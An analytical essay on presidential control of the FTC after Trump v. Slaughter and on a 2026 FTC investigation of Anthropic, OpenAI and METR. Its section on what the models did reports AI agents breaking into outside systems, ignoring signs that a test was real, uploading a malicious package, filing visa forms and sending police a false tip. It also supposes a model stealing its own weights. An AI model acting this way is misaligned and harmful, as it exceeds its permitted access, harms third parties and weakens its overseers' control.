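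On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, which concerned Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before her appointment. The justices voted 5-4 to leave her in office while her lawsuit continues, and Roberts again wrote the opinion. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow. The Court said the government's position would make Fed governors at-will employees, breaking with a national tradition of shielding central banking from political interference.

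The Court also wrote in *Cook* that the appearance of independence, as well as the fact of it, is key to the Fed's design. Sotomayor quoted the line in her *Slaughter* dissent and asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy. An agency that tells the public whether a company has lied would seem to need that appearance too. But Roberts based the Fed's exception on history, not on how much an agency's work depends on public trust. The founders had a national bank that presidents did not control, but nothing like the FTC.

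### What the ruling left in place

The Court struck one clause from the FTC Act, the limit on removing commissioners. In a footnote, Roberts noted that the Court had cut invalid removal limits from statutes in earlier cases and kept the rest, and he left any challenge to that approach for another case. The rules on the Commission's five seats, staggered terms, Senate confirmation, voting and party balance remain in force. The agency also keeps its powers, including the power to hear its own cases. Gorsuch wrote in his concurrence that this power is now under White House control.

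These rules limit the president less than they used to. A commissioner can now expect to serve at most seven years before needing a new appointment, and the president can end the term at any time. The Senate can reject a nominee, but it can't stop the president from firing a commissioner. A proposal still needs a majority, but every commissioner who votes on it now depends on the president to keep the job.

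The party-balance rule has lost the most force. It limits how many commissioners can come from one party but doesn't guarantee the other party a seat, so a Commission of only three Republicans, or only two, is legal. A president can legally refuse to nominate anyone from the opposing party, and he can now fire any of its commissioners he inherits. Sotomayor made this point in June and told her readers to "look at the FTC today".

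An empty minority seat deprives outsiders of a rare view of the weaknesses in a case. A minority commissioner usually loses the vote but can read the staff's confidential file and publish a dissent. In the LabMD case, Commissioner Rosch objected to the agency's demand two years before the Tiversa evidence began to lose credibility.

Congress could discourage presidents from leaving seats vacant. The Congressional Research Service suggests a quorum rule, which would stop an agency from acting with too few members present, or a requirement for more than a bare majority. If the FTC needed four members to act, a president would have to fill the fourth seat from outside his own party once three seats were filled from it. The president would probably veto such a bill. If it became law, he could still leave the seat empty and the agency unable to act, which might suit him if he wanted less enforcement.

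### Who has served since January 2025

The Commission has had no Democratic majority since Khan left and no Democrats since March 2025, except for a few days when court orders reinstated Slaughter.

| From | Republicans | Democrats | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2 | 3 | Trump made Ferguson chairman |
| Khan's resignation, weeks later | 2 | 2 | The outgoing chair left |
| March 2025 | 2 | 0 | Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya |
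| April 2025 | 3 | 0 | Mark Meador took Khan's former seat |
| November 2025 | 2 | 0 | Melissa Holyoak left to become a federal prosecutor in Utah |

The Commission still had only two members, both Republicans, when the Court ruled in June 2026. A proposal fails on a 1-1 tie, so when both members take part, the agency can act only by a 2-0 vote. Before the firings, a unanimous vote such as the 5-0 decision to accuse GoDaddy showed that commissioners from both parties had looked at the evidence and agreed, which a 2-0 vote by two Republicans does not show.

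Trump has tried to add a third Republican commissioner. He nominated David MacNeil, the chief executive of the car accessories company WeatherTech, but withdrew the nomination in November 2026. That month he nominated Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work and would be the third Republican, according to *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026). His hearing was on December 1, as the administration hurried to get nominees confirmed before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Mufarrige has also worked at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a payments company and a large law firm. He would know the agency's security cases well, but he would also vote on cases prepared by staff he had supervised.

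If the Senate confirms Mufarrige, the party limit will bar Trump from filling the last two seats with Republicans, but nothing will require him to fill them. Slaughter won't be returning soon, since she has taken a job at New York University's law school (Keith, 2026, *Former FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter Joins NYU Law*).

A similar dispute at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, shows how little the Senate minority can do. Democratic senators asked Trump to pair his Republican nominee, Danielle Thumann Severs, with a second term for Anna Gomez, the FCC's only remaining Democrat. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026) collects their statements, which go back to April 2025. The Democrats boycotted the committee's vote in November 2026, but it still sent Severs to the full Senate, according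 to Mollenkamp's *FCC pick advanced by Senate Commerce after Democratic boycott* (2026).

Democrats will have more power once they control the Senate, because they can then refuse to confirm anyone until Trump nominates a Democrat. Their leverage over the FTC will still be limited, since Trump can leave the seats empty and the agency has already brought and settled cases with two members.

### The executive order of February 2025

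Trump began to bring the FTC under White House direction a month before he fired its Democratic commissioners. On February 18, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14215, which applies to the independent agencies. The order covers the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks but exempts its monetary policy.

The order requires these agencies to send important draft regulations to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that has reviewed other agencies' rules since the 1980s. Gorsuch cited this requirement in 2026 as one of several ways presidents can increase their influence over agencies. The requirement should have a limited effect on security claims, because the FTC judges them mostly through individual cases. The office would review a general rule about how AI companies may advertise their security, but not a complaint against one developer.

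Another part of the order could affect individual cases by making the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive branch employees. Employees may not contradict those opinions in regulations, guidance or lawsuits without permission. If the attorney general decided that a safety framework is not advertising, or that the theft of model weights does not injure consumers, FTC lawyers would have to follow that opinion even if the commissioners thought it was wrong. The order doesn't let anyone dictate facts, such as whether two people approved each request for the weights, but a binding legal opinion may end an investigation before the FTC establishes those facts.

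The order also requires the heads of these agencies to coordinate their priorities with White House advisers, and lets the White House budget office adjust their spending to advance the president's policies. The White House therefore has some say over the FTC's expertise as well as its votes, since it could steer money towards or away from hiring technologists.

When Trump signed the order, a commissioner who ignored it could argue that disobedience was not one of the three permitted grounds for dismissal. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, commissioners can no longer make that argument. Gibson Dunn says the ruling could allow "more direct White House influence" over the FTC's consumer protection priorities, and the executive order already gives the White House a procedure for exercising that influence.

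The FTC's staff are less certain to be protected. Gorsuch mentions a 2026 rule that places tens of thousands more government jobs, some at independent agencies, in a category that lacks the usual protection against dismissal. The category is meant for people who make or advocate policy. An engineer who reads access logs doesn't obviously belong in it, but the administration has a lot of influence over which jobs are included.

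The Court also did not decide whether the president can directly fire lower-ranking officials whom an agency's leaders appoint. At the argument, the government did not deny that its reasoning would also apply to them. The Congressional Research Service says the ruling may affect administrative law judges such as Michael Chappell, who dismissed the FTC's case against LabMD.

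## Does presidential control make the FTC's findings less trustworthy?

Presidential control gives people more reason to doubt the FTC's leniency than its accusations. If the agency accuses a developer of lying about its security and the developer contests the accusation, a federal court can eventually test the evidence. If the agency never investigates, drops a case or settles on easy terms, outsiders can rarely tell whether it had good reasons. Since June 2026, the president has been able to fire a commissioner over any of these decisions.

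### Where pressure could change a security case

A White House might want the FTC to go easy on a developer it likes or make trouble for one that has annoyed it.

| Decision | To help a developer | To hurt a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies to investigate | Ignore a tip that its weights have weak protection | Demand every security record since its founding |
| Which claims to test | Check that it holds the certificate it advertises, and leave alone its claim to stop foreign spies | Search hundreds of statements for one careless sentence |
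| When to stop | Close the case before the engineers testify | Keep the case open for years without accusing it of anything |
| What a settlement requires | A promise not to mislead customers again | Twenty years of intrusive assessments |
| What the public learns | No commissioner remains to object that the case was strong | No commissioner remains to object that the case is weak |

The FTC could do any of this without making a factual error. Suppose two developers promise that a second employee approves every request for the weights, but both let administrators skip this step. If the agency investigates only the developer that the White House dislikes, its complaint will be accurate, but customers may wrongly conclude that the other developer is safer.

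The antitrust scholar Herb Hovenkamp, quoted in Axios' *What the Supreme Court's decision means for the FTC* (2026), says the president can now "realistically threaten" commissioners with dismissal over how they rule. The White House may not need to ask for a particular finding, because commissioners can tell from the news which AI companies the president is angry with.

Regulators also have selfish motives unrelated to the president. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that ambitious officials may pursue popular targets for the headlines and neglect harms that are harder to see. Weak protection for model weights is hard to see until someone steals them. The argument is theoretical, and it applies to independent agencies too.

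### The case for presidential control

Protection from dismissal shields bad commissioners as well as good ones. If protected commissioners ignored a developer's false claims because they hoped to work for it later, voters could do little until the commissioners' terms ended. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Trump v. Slaughter* by making the president responsible for commissioners. The law firm Weil notes that the Court cited James Madison's "chain of dependence", which runs from the lowest officials up to the president and from the president to the public. A president whose FTC overlooked a disastrous theft of model weights might well lose votes over it at the next election.

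The FTC was also less independent before the ruling than its admirers suggest. The president already picked the chair, who appoints the bureau heads and controls much of the agency's daily work. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former FTC technologist, told Axios that the agency's bipartisanship had depended on its leaders' restraint and had eroded under President Biden. Ferguson told senators that Biden's Commission had consisted of three Democrats for more than a year, although the Republicans had resigned.

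Former officials disagree about how much the legal protection ever achieved. The American Antitrust Institute's *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) summarises an August conference at which Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair, credited the FTC's good habits mainly to custom. Bilal Sayyed, a former head of its policy planning office, pointed out that many executive agencies work well even though the president can fire their leaders. This is a fair point, since few people distrust federal meat inspectors' findings because the president can dismiss the agriculture secretary.

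Courts also still decide the cases that companies contest. Axios expects the agency to keep doing its job as the law describes it, and the Congressional Research Service says the ruling's long-term effects are hard to predict.

The accountability argument is weakest for decisions that the public never hears about. Voters can't punish a president for his officials' decision to drop an investigation if they don't know about it. They also choose a president on hundreds of issues, and how well the FTC examines AI developers' security is unlikely to be a priority for any of them.

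### What Ferguson told the Senate

On April 15, 2026, about ten weeks before the ruling, Ferguson and Meador testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, Senator Andy Kim asked whether Trump or anyone in his administration had asked Ferguson to take up or avoid particular cases. Ferguson said no, and that none of them had asked him to rule in a particular way either. When Kim asked whether he would obey such a request from the president, Ferguson said he followed the president's "lawful orders", as an officer must.

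Senator Ed Markey then asked whether Ferguson had ever discussed a specific investigation, demand, merger review or enforcement decision with anyone at the White House. Ferguson replied, without saying yes or no, that he doesn't repeat his conversations with the president but had discussed "policy questions that are in front of the FTC" with White House advisers, as he said he was obliged to do. Markey asked again and got nearly the same reply.

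Ferguson's denial to Kim deserves some weight, because lying to Congress is a crime. But he denied only that he had received requests, and left open whether he had discussed particular cases. An adviser could ask how an investigation was going, or mention that the president was unhappy with a company, without requesting anything. "Policy questions" could also include issues that decide a case against one company, such as whether a developer's safety framework counts as advertising.

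Markey went much further and accused Ferguson of acting as the president's "political enforcer". He inferred this mainly from the overlap between the FTC's targets and Trump's opponents, and from Ferguson's heavily redacted calendar. He also said the agency's report on more than six million consumer complaints from 2024 never mentioned gender-affirming care, a subject the FTC had chosen to pursue. Ferguson replied that the agency had received thousands of complaints about it after asking the public for information. Those complaints may justify continuing the work, but they don't explain why the FTC asked for information in the first place.

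Ferguson openly takes his priorities from the president. He calls the agency the "Trump-Vance FTC", and Kim quoted his written statement that it is "proud to carry out the president's agenda". He told senators that the FTC should not become a general regulator of AI, partly because that would not fit the president's priorities. But he said the agency would pursue AI companies that misrepresent what their products can do, and that the law already bars companies from misrepresenting their security. By that reasoning, the FTC should act if a company makes a false claim about the security of its model weights.

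### The Media Matters demand

The strongest evidence that the FTC has used its powers to punish someone comes from an investigation unrelated to security. In November 2023, Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the media, reported that ads for major brands had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Several companies paused their advertising. Elon Musk, who owns X, sued Media Matters and later became an adviser to Trump.

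In May 2025, the FTC began investigating whether Media Matters had illegally colluded with advertisers, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). The agency issued a very broad civil investigative demand for, among other things, every study of digital advertising platforms that the group had conducted or sponsored, the data and code needed to replicate those studies, and the group's budgets, according to an order of the D.C. Circuit (2025).

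Media Matters sued, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its reporting. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in August 2025. MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says* reports that she found the group would probably prove that the agency had acted with "retaliatory animus" in violation of the First Amendment. In October, an appeals panel voted 2-1 to leave her order in place while the FTC appealed. The majority noted that the agency had not said in its demand what law Media Matters might have broken.

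Judge Justin Walker dissented, calling the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* in Today's General Counsel. The majority accepted that the FTC might still show it would have sent the demand anyway.

The agency never had to show this. On April 16, 2026, the day after Ferguson's testimony, it withdrew the demand, saying a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters dropped its lawsuit on May 4, after the FTC confirmed that the group was not a target of any investigation and promised never to send it a "substantially similar" demand. Media Matters (2026) called this a "complete and total victory". Three of the four judges who ruled on the injunction had sided with the group at a preliminary stage, but the case ended before any court made a final finding of retaliation.

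This is serious evidence of political bias, but it doesn't show that the White House ordered the investigation. Ferguson seems to have formed his view of such groups without prompting. In November 2024, before he became chairman, he accused another media-rating organisation, the Global Disinformation Index, of leading "collusive ad-boycotts". Even before *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could get the investigations he wanted by appointing someone who already wanted them. The power to fire matters if that appointee or another commissioner has second thoughts.

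The FTC withdrew two similar demands on the same day, one to the Global Disinformation Index and one to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets. NewsGuard's experience is more worrying for a frontier developer. It had given the FTC over 41,000 pages and taken part in at least ten working sessions with FTC staff before it petitioned the agency to cancel the demand, and the agency refused. A developer that cooperated that much before going to court could have given the FTC detailed descriptions of its defences by the time the FTC withdrew the demand.

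A developer might also find retaliation harder to prove. It would have to show that the FTC was punishing it for protected speech, such as criticism of the president's AI policy. If the FTC also had a plausible worry about the developer's security, it could argue that it would have investigated anyway.

Losing in court doesn't always stop the agency, either. Techdirt, a site fiercely critical of Ferguson, reported in June 2026 that the FTC had sued a transgender health nonprofit a month after a court found that the agency's investigation violated the First Amendment.

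### The AI Action Plan and Rytr

The FTC's treatment of Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, raises the opposite worry, that the agency will be too lenient. In 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of giving users the means to deceive people, because the tool could generate large numbers of customer reviews without regard to accuracy. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the review service. Ferguson and Holyoak, then in the minority, dissented.

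In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called on the FTC to review its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC cancelled the Rytr order on December 22, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

The FTC's explanation in *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* is mostly legal. The agency said its original complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review made with the tool, or that Rytr knew of any customer using it to break the law. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers. These are serious objections, and he raised them ten months before the plan existed. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, issued three days before Trump took office, Ferguson (2025) also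 warned the Commission not to "charge headlong to regulate AI".

The White House gave Ferguson a reason to reopen the Rytr case but didn't change his mind about it. The FTC began its explanation with the president's executive order on AI and wrote that his AI plan "requires" the agency to conduct the review.

The White House's test of whether an order burdens innovation is more worrying than the result in this case, because it doesn't depend on whether the company told the truth. Twenty years of vulnerability scans, penetration tests and outside assessments would burden any developer. The FTC could prove that a developer had lied about protecting its weights, impose those requirements, and later come under pressure to cancel them because they slowed the developer down.

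The agency says it will still hold companies accountable if they deceive consumers about their AI's capabilities, and a false security promise is much closer to that kind of deception than Rytr's conduct was. But the procedure for cancelling an order offers little protection. The commissioners can cancel one if they decide the public interest requires it. Rytr consented, as almost any company would, and nobody in the proceeding had to defend the original order.

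The White House has also told the FTC which legal questions to address. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) describes a December 2025 executive order in which Trump directed the FTC chairman to issue a policy statement on when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs. The agency proposed its statement on July 1, 2026, two days after the Supreme Court's ruling. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, says the statement closely follows the administration's AI agenda. Although the statement is a legal position rather than a factual finding about a company's security, such positions can determine which findings the agency tries to make.

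### Pepsi and OkCupid

At the April hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, alleged that the FTC had dropped a case against Pepsi shortly after the company made a "major contribution" to the president. The agency had sued Pepsi on January 17, 2025, under a 1930s law against price discrimination between retailers. The Commission's three Democrats had outvoted its two Republicans to bring the suit. In May, the Commission had three Republicans and no Democrats, and it voted unanimously to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Nixes Antitrust Lawsuit Against PepsiCo Over Pricing* (2025).

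Ferguson (2025) gave the agency's reasons in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Holyoak joined. Ferguson wrote that the Democrats had no evidence for their most important allegations and had filed the case for "nakedly political purposes". He said the agency couldn't justify spending what might be millions of dollars on it.

At the hearing, Cantwell supported her allegation only with the timing of the contribution. Ferguson had already objected in January that there was no evidence Pepsi had treated competing retailers differently. His earlier objection makes her explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

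Outsiders can't easily tell which side described the evidence correctly, because much of it is in the FTC's confidential files. None of the commissioners who had voted to sue was still at the agency to answer Ferguson. If the FTC closed a case about model weights "for lack of evidence", the public would have the same problem, and much of the evidence would also be too sensitive to publish.

Cantwell also criticised a settlement with the dating services Match and OkCupid. She said they had deceived consumers and violated their privacy, yet the FTC had required only that they not deceive people in future. The agency usually can't get money for a first violation of Section 5, so the terms may not reflect favouritism. Ferguson told her he could have done more in one of the cases she mentioned, apparently this one, if Congress had restored the FTC's power to seek refunds.

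### Would protected commissioners have acted differently?

Ferguson's record roughly separates the effect of threatening to fire commissioners from the effect of replacing them. He opposed the Rytr and Pepsi cases when he was in the minority under Biden. He still opposed them as chairman under Trump, and he ended both after the other votes on the commission had changed.

| Case | Original vote | Later vote | Likely later vote if Slaughter and Bedoya had stayed |
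|---|---|---|---|
| Pepsi | 3-2 to sue | 3-0 to dismiss | 3-2 to dismiss |
| Rytr | 3-2 to approve the order | 2-0 to cancel it | 2-2, leaving the order in place |

The last column assumes that both Democrats would have stood by their earlier votes and that nobody else would have joined or left. On that assumption, the firings removed two likely dissents in the Pepsi case but did not change the result. They probably helped Rytr by preventing a tie, although Trump might have filled Holyoak's empty seat sooner if he had needed the vote. Two prominent cases can't show how removal protection affects enforcement in general, but they do show that dismissals can change a decision about an AI company without anyone threatening the commissioners who remain.

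Mary Engle, a former FTC official, told the August conference that Joe Simons, the chairman during Trump's first term, had refused a White House request to investigate political speech. Trump could have demoted him but could not lawfully have fired him from the Commission for refusing. Today, a president could immediately fire a chairman who refused.

Ohlhausen would answer that Simons was following custom, and Ferguson's own history partly supports this. He told Kim that Biden "absolutely" had the right to remove him, yet he wrote dozens of dissents under Biden, who never fired him for them. But commissioners now serve under a president who has dismissed two of their colleagues for political reasons, so they have much less reason to rely on that custom. Andrew Gavil, a law professor at Howard University, warned the conference that once one president breaks such a norm, others may follow.

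Asked about the lack of dissenting commissioners, Ferguson told the Senate that dissent is useful when a majority is "departing from the law", and that the Commission under Trump had not had that problem. But one reason outsiders need dissenters is to find out whether the majority is departing from the law. In his own dissents in the Rytr and Pepsi cases, Ferguson publicly identified where he thought evidence was missing, before either case had ended. In a case about model weights, a dissenting commissioner could disclose that a developer's testers had never tested the servers that held the weights.

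A minority commissioner also needs to hear from the staff. Slaughter told the August conference that when a court briefly reinstated her, she learned that the chairman had made a new rule forbidding staff to communicate directly with the other commissioners. Slaughter is not a neutral witness, but the rule she describes would be especially harmful in a security case. Most commissioners are lawyers and would depend on the technologists to explain a red-team report. If a technologist thought the chairman had misread it, the other commissioners might not find out.

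Monica Vaca, a former deputy head of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, said that having to satisfy five commissioners improved the staff's work because it made them prepare for difficult questions before going to court. Meador told the Senate that he and Ferguson still discuss cases with each other and with staff, and that the lack of Democrats was not harming the agency's work. Two people who agree on most things can still catch mistakes, but they are less likely to question an assumption they share.

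### What courts can check

Courts offer the best protection against an FTC that wants to punish a company. The FTC needs a judge to enforce a civil investigative demand, and Media Matters got a court to block the one it received before the agency had asked for enforcement, which the Americans for Prosperity Foundation describes as "almost unheard of". Such early challenges may become easier. Dreid (2026) reports in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* that the Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy center in spring 2026, and that Media Matters said the case supported its own right to sue early.

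How closely a court examines a contested accusation depends on where the FTC brings it. If the agency sues in federal court, a judge hears the witnesses and decides what happened. If it uses its own hearing process, the commissioners make the final findings of fact, and an appeals court must accept those findings if enough evidence supports them. At the conference, former commissioner William Kovacic cited the merger between the biotech companies Illumina and Grail as an example. The appeals court sent the case back because the FTC had made a legal error, but deferred to the agency's findings of fact.

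That deference made more sense when Congress had made the commissioners hard to fire. Suppose an approval log could mean either that an administrator bypassed the two-person rule or that the system recorded an emergency repair badly. Commissioners who depend on the president for their jobs could choose the first reading, and an appeals court might uphold it if the evidence reasonably supported it. A developer would be safer in front of a trial judge, but the FTC chooses whether to bring the case in court or before its own commissioners.

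Many companies never go before a judge. At the April hearing, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who supports the president's power to fire commissioners, complained that businesses often give in to the FTC because a public fight could ruin their reputations. A frontier developer could afford the lawyers, but it might still settle when the FTC's case is weak to avoid discussing its security defences in open court.

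Courts do much less to stop leniency. When the Justice Department settles an antitrust lawsuit, the Tunney Act requires a federal judge to decide whether the settlement is in the public interest. No such requirement applies to the FTC's consent orders. The public can comment on them, but the commissioners decide whether to act on the comments. Customers who think the FTC was too lenient with a developer can't sue the developer themselves under Section 5 either.

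A decision not to investigate is the hardest to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the courts to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the use of certain drugs in executions. The Supreme Court refused, holding that courts should generally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. This presumption is practical, because no agency can pursue every violation and judges are poorly placed to set its priorities. But if the FTC ignored strong evidence that a favoured developer had lied about its security, a court would almost certainly not make it act.

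### What companies and customers may conclude

Companies have started to adjust. On July 1, 2026, the law firm Haynes Boone advised businesses in *3 Tips for Brands Following SCOTUS's Trump v. Slaughter Decision* to pay closer attention to the FTC's public messages, because the Commission's membership may now change faster than before. Lawyers at the firm Wiley wrote in Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* that greater presidential control makes enforcement more responsive to changes of administration. Haynes Boone's advice is sensible, but a developer could take it too far and decide that good relations with the White House protect it better than good evidence for its security claims.

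Good relations with the White House may not be enough to spare AI developers an FTC investigation, though. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that news of the FTC's investigation came one day after tech leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House.

Ben Rossen, a former FTC staff member who now works at OpenAI, wrote after the ruling that it had become much harder, "if not impossible", to create a federal body that could assess frontier models free from political influence. OpenAI is under investigation, so he has an interest in the agency's reputation, but customers have reason to share his concern.

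Customers can trust some findings more than others. If the FTC accused a developer that was close to the president, the accusation would be quite convincing, because the commissioners would have risked their jobs to make it. If it cleared the same developer, customers would learn very little. If the developer had quarrelled with the White House, a clearance would be convincing, but customers would be wise to wait for a court to test an accusation.

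This way of reading the FTC's decisions works only if outsiders know how the president felt about the company when the commissioners voted. His view of an AI company can change within months, and an investigation may take years.

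## What does the 2026 investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and METR show?

The FTC is now investigating two frontier developers, and President Trump has been fighting one of them for most of the year. The agency hasn't accused either company of breaking the law, and the investigation may never produce a finding. But it already offers a little evidence about the FTC's technical ability and more about the political pressure on its chairman.

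### How the investigation began

An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation on September 30, 2026. The agency had opened it that summer to examine the risks AI companies' technology poses to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The New York Post had first reported the investigation earlier that day, citing administration officials.

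The officials' accounts of when the investigation began are inconsistent. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior FTC official told the Post that Ferguson had begun the investigation "a few weeks ago", but also that he had begun it before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI disclosed in July that more than 1,000 of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

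The date Ferguson opened the investigation would help explain why he opened it. Anthropic didn't start checking its own records for similar failures until after OpenAI's disclosure. If Ferguson opened the investigation before that disclosure, neither company had yet told the public about these break-ins, and it is unclear what he was looking for. If he opened it in late August or September, the break-ins are the obvious explanation.

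| Date (2026) | The investigation | Anthropic and the administration |
|---|---|---|
| August 27 | | A federal judge rules for Anthropic against the Pentagon |
| September 25 | | An appeals court rules against Anthropic in a parallel case |
| September 29 | | AI leaders, including Anthropic's, sign a safety accord at the White House |
| September 30 | The FTC confirms that it is investigating | |
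| October 4 | | Trump names Ferguson as one of four leaders of a new AI task force |
| October 9 | | The task force condemns "fraudulent" use of government systems by Anthropic's models |
| October 14 | The FTC sends document demands to Anthropic and OpenAI | |
| October 26 | The FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives | Anthropic publishes the filing for its stock market listing |

Little seems to have become public since October 26. By then the FTC had said it would send demands to more organisations, but it had not announced sending one to METR.

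### What the models did

OpenAI's agents may have been active at Hugging Face well before the company's disclosure, since Reuters later reported that they had probed the platform in May. Anthropic eventually counted four incidents in which its models got into outside systems during misconfigured security tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and how the models discounted evidence to the contrary. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

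More incidents came to light after the FTC confirmed its investigation. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department didn't process any of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. An Anthropic model also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide.

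The investigation concerns how models behave and has little to do with whether somebody could steal their weights, so it is an imperfect test of the FTC's ability to judge weight security. It resembles the GoDaddy case more than a dispute over foreign spies, because the companies have admitted that the failures happened and existing records should show how.

It isn't obvious what law the companies would have broken. The people these models harmed were mostly not Anthropic's or OpenAI's customers, and a visa form that nobody processed is weak evidence of substantial injury. The FTC's unfairness claim against D-Link failed because it didn't allege any harm to consumers. Harm to Hugging Face would better support an unfairness claim, since businesses can count as consumers. As with weight security, a deception claim looks stronger, if the FTC can find a promise about safe testing or reliable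 safeguards that was untrue when the company made it.

### Could the demands reach model weights?

Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC hasn't published them, so outsiders can't check how they define these terms, and whether the agency will learn anything about model weights depends on those definitions.

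The request about incidents is the most promising. If the FTC defines a security incident as any unauthorised access to a company's systems, each developer would have to produce its files on attempted break-ins, stolen passwords and employees who looked at material they shouldn't have. Those files are some of the best evidence of how well the company guards its weights. The FTC won't get them if its definition covers only misbehaviour by models in tests.

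"Safeguards" has the same ambiguity. AI companies use the word both for the filters that stop customers from misusing a model and for the security controls that stop thieves from copying it. A demand about the filters alone would not cover Anthropic's two-person approval rule. The request for marketing materials could matter more than it seems to, since a developer likely makes its strongest security promises in the documents its sales staff send to banks and hospitals, which outsiders rarely see. Privacy policies should be the least useful because they concern customers' data, though the same logins and servers may also protect the models.

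A model that can break into a stranger's servers might also be able to steal its own weights from its developer's servers, particularly if the developer has given it access to internal systems. Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from its protection claim, and it isn't clear whether such a model would count as one. An investigator who already had the transcripts of these incidents would be well placed to ask.

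So the FTC could extend its investigation from the incidents to the security of the model weights without sending new demands, if someone on its staff sees the connection. It could also finish the investigation without asking about theft.

### Who is doing the technical work?

No public report seems to identify any technologists on the case or confirm that there are any. The news coverage is about Ferguson, unnamed officials and the executives they want to question. The Office of Technology may still be involved, since the agency rarely publicizes who works on an investigation, but outsiders have only indirect evidence of whether it is.

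The length of the demands is weak evidence of whether the FTC's staff understand the systems they are asking about. FTC demands usually begin with pages of definitions and instructions, and a lawyer can write a very long list of questions about a system without understanding it. The specificity of the questions would be better evidence. For the failed security tests, a technologist would ask for the network settings of the test environment, the contract that made somebody responsible for isolating it, the full transcripts, any alerts that went off, and the date a person first read them.

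Even an able staff would find the incidents hard to judge. Anthropic's lawyers might argue that the company took reasonable care and that nobody could have predicted what its models did. To assess that argument, the FTC would need someone who can read thousands of lines of an agent's actions, find the point at which the information available to the agent first indicated that the target was real, and judge whether a competent developer would have had a monitor to detect that. This is a different skill from testing a network. The FTC lists AI and machine learning among its specialities, but few people anywhere have done this kind of analysis, and many of them work for the companies under investigation or for evaluators such as METR.

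Both companies had also published accounts of the break-ins before the FTC sent a demand, so the agency started from the companies' versions of events. It will have shown some competence if it finds something material that the companies left out.

### Why METR?

METR is a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do, including how well they carry out long tasks without human help. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, call METR a prominent safety watchdog and report that an FTC official confirmed the investigation covers the group.

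METR's position in the investigation is unclear. Some reports describe it as a target alongside the two companies. CBS News reported only that the FTC planned to request information from it, and Curi's source mentioned later demands to "third party AI organizations", which would fit a witness better than a suspect. A witness role would also fit the law better, because Section 5 applies to corporations that do business for their own or their members' profit. It doesn't cover most genuine charities, but the FTC can demand evidence from almost anyone who may have it.

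The FTC has good reasons to question an evaluator such as METR. Developers cite outside tests when they describe their models as safe, and an agency that wanted to know whether "independently tested" meant anything would have to ask the tester. METR would know what access it had, what the developer withheld, and whether the published summary matched its findings. The FTC also learned from its experience with Tiversa that it is risky to accept an outside firm's evidence without checking it.

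But the FTC may need help from people like METR's staff, who have more practice than almost anyone in government at reading what AI agents do. The agency can't easily hire an organisation as a neutral expert while investigating it. Even if METR turns out to be only a witness, its lawyers will want its staff to answer questions and volunteer nothing. Losing METR's help would matter less in a case about model weights, since guarding them isn't its speciality.

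A 50-page demand that only irritates a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could take a small nonprofit months of work to answer. If publishing a candid evaluation can lead to a federal investigation, some other evaluators may publish less or stick to safer subjects, and the FTC would then have fewer outside findings to compare with the developers' claims. The FTC could reduce this risk by announcing that METR is a witness, if that is the case.

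### Ferguson's second job

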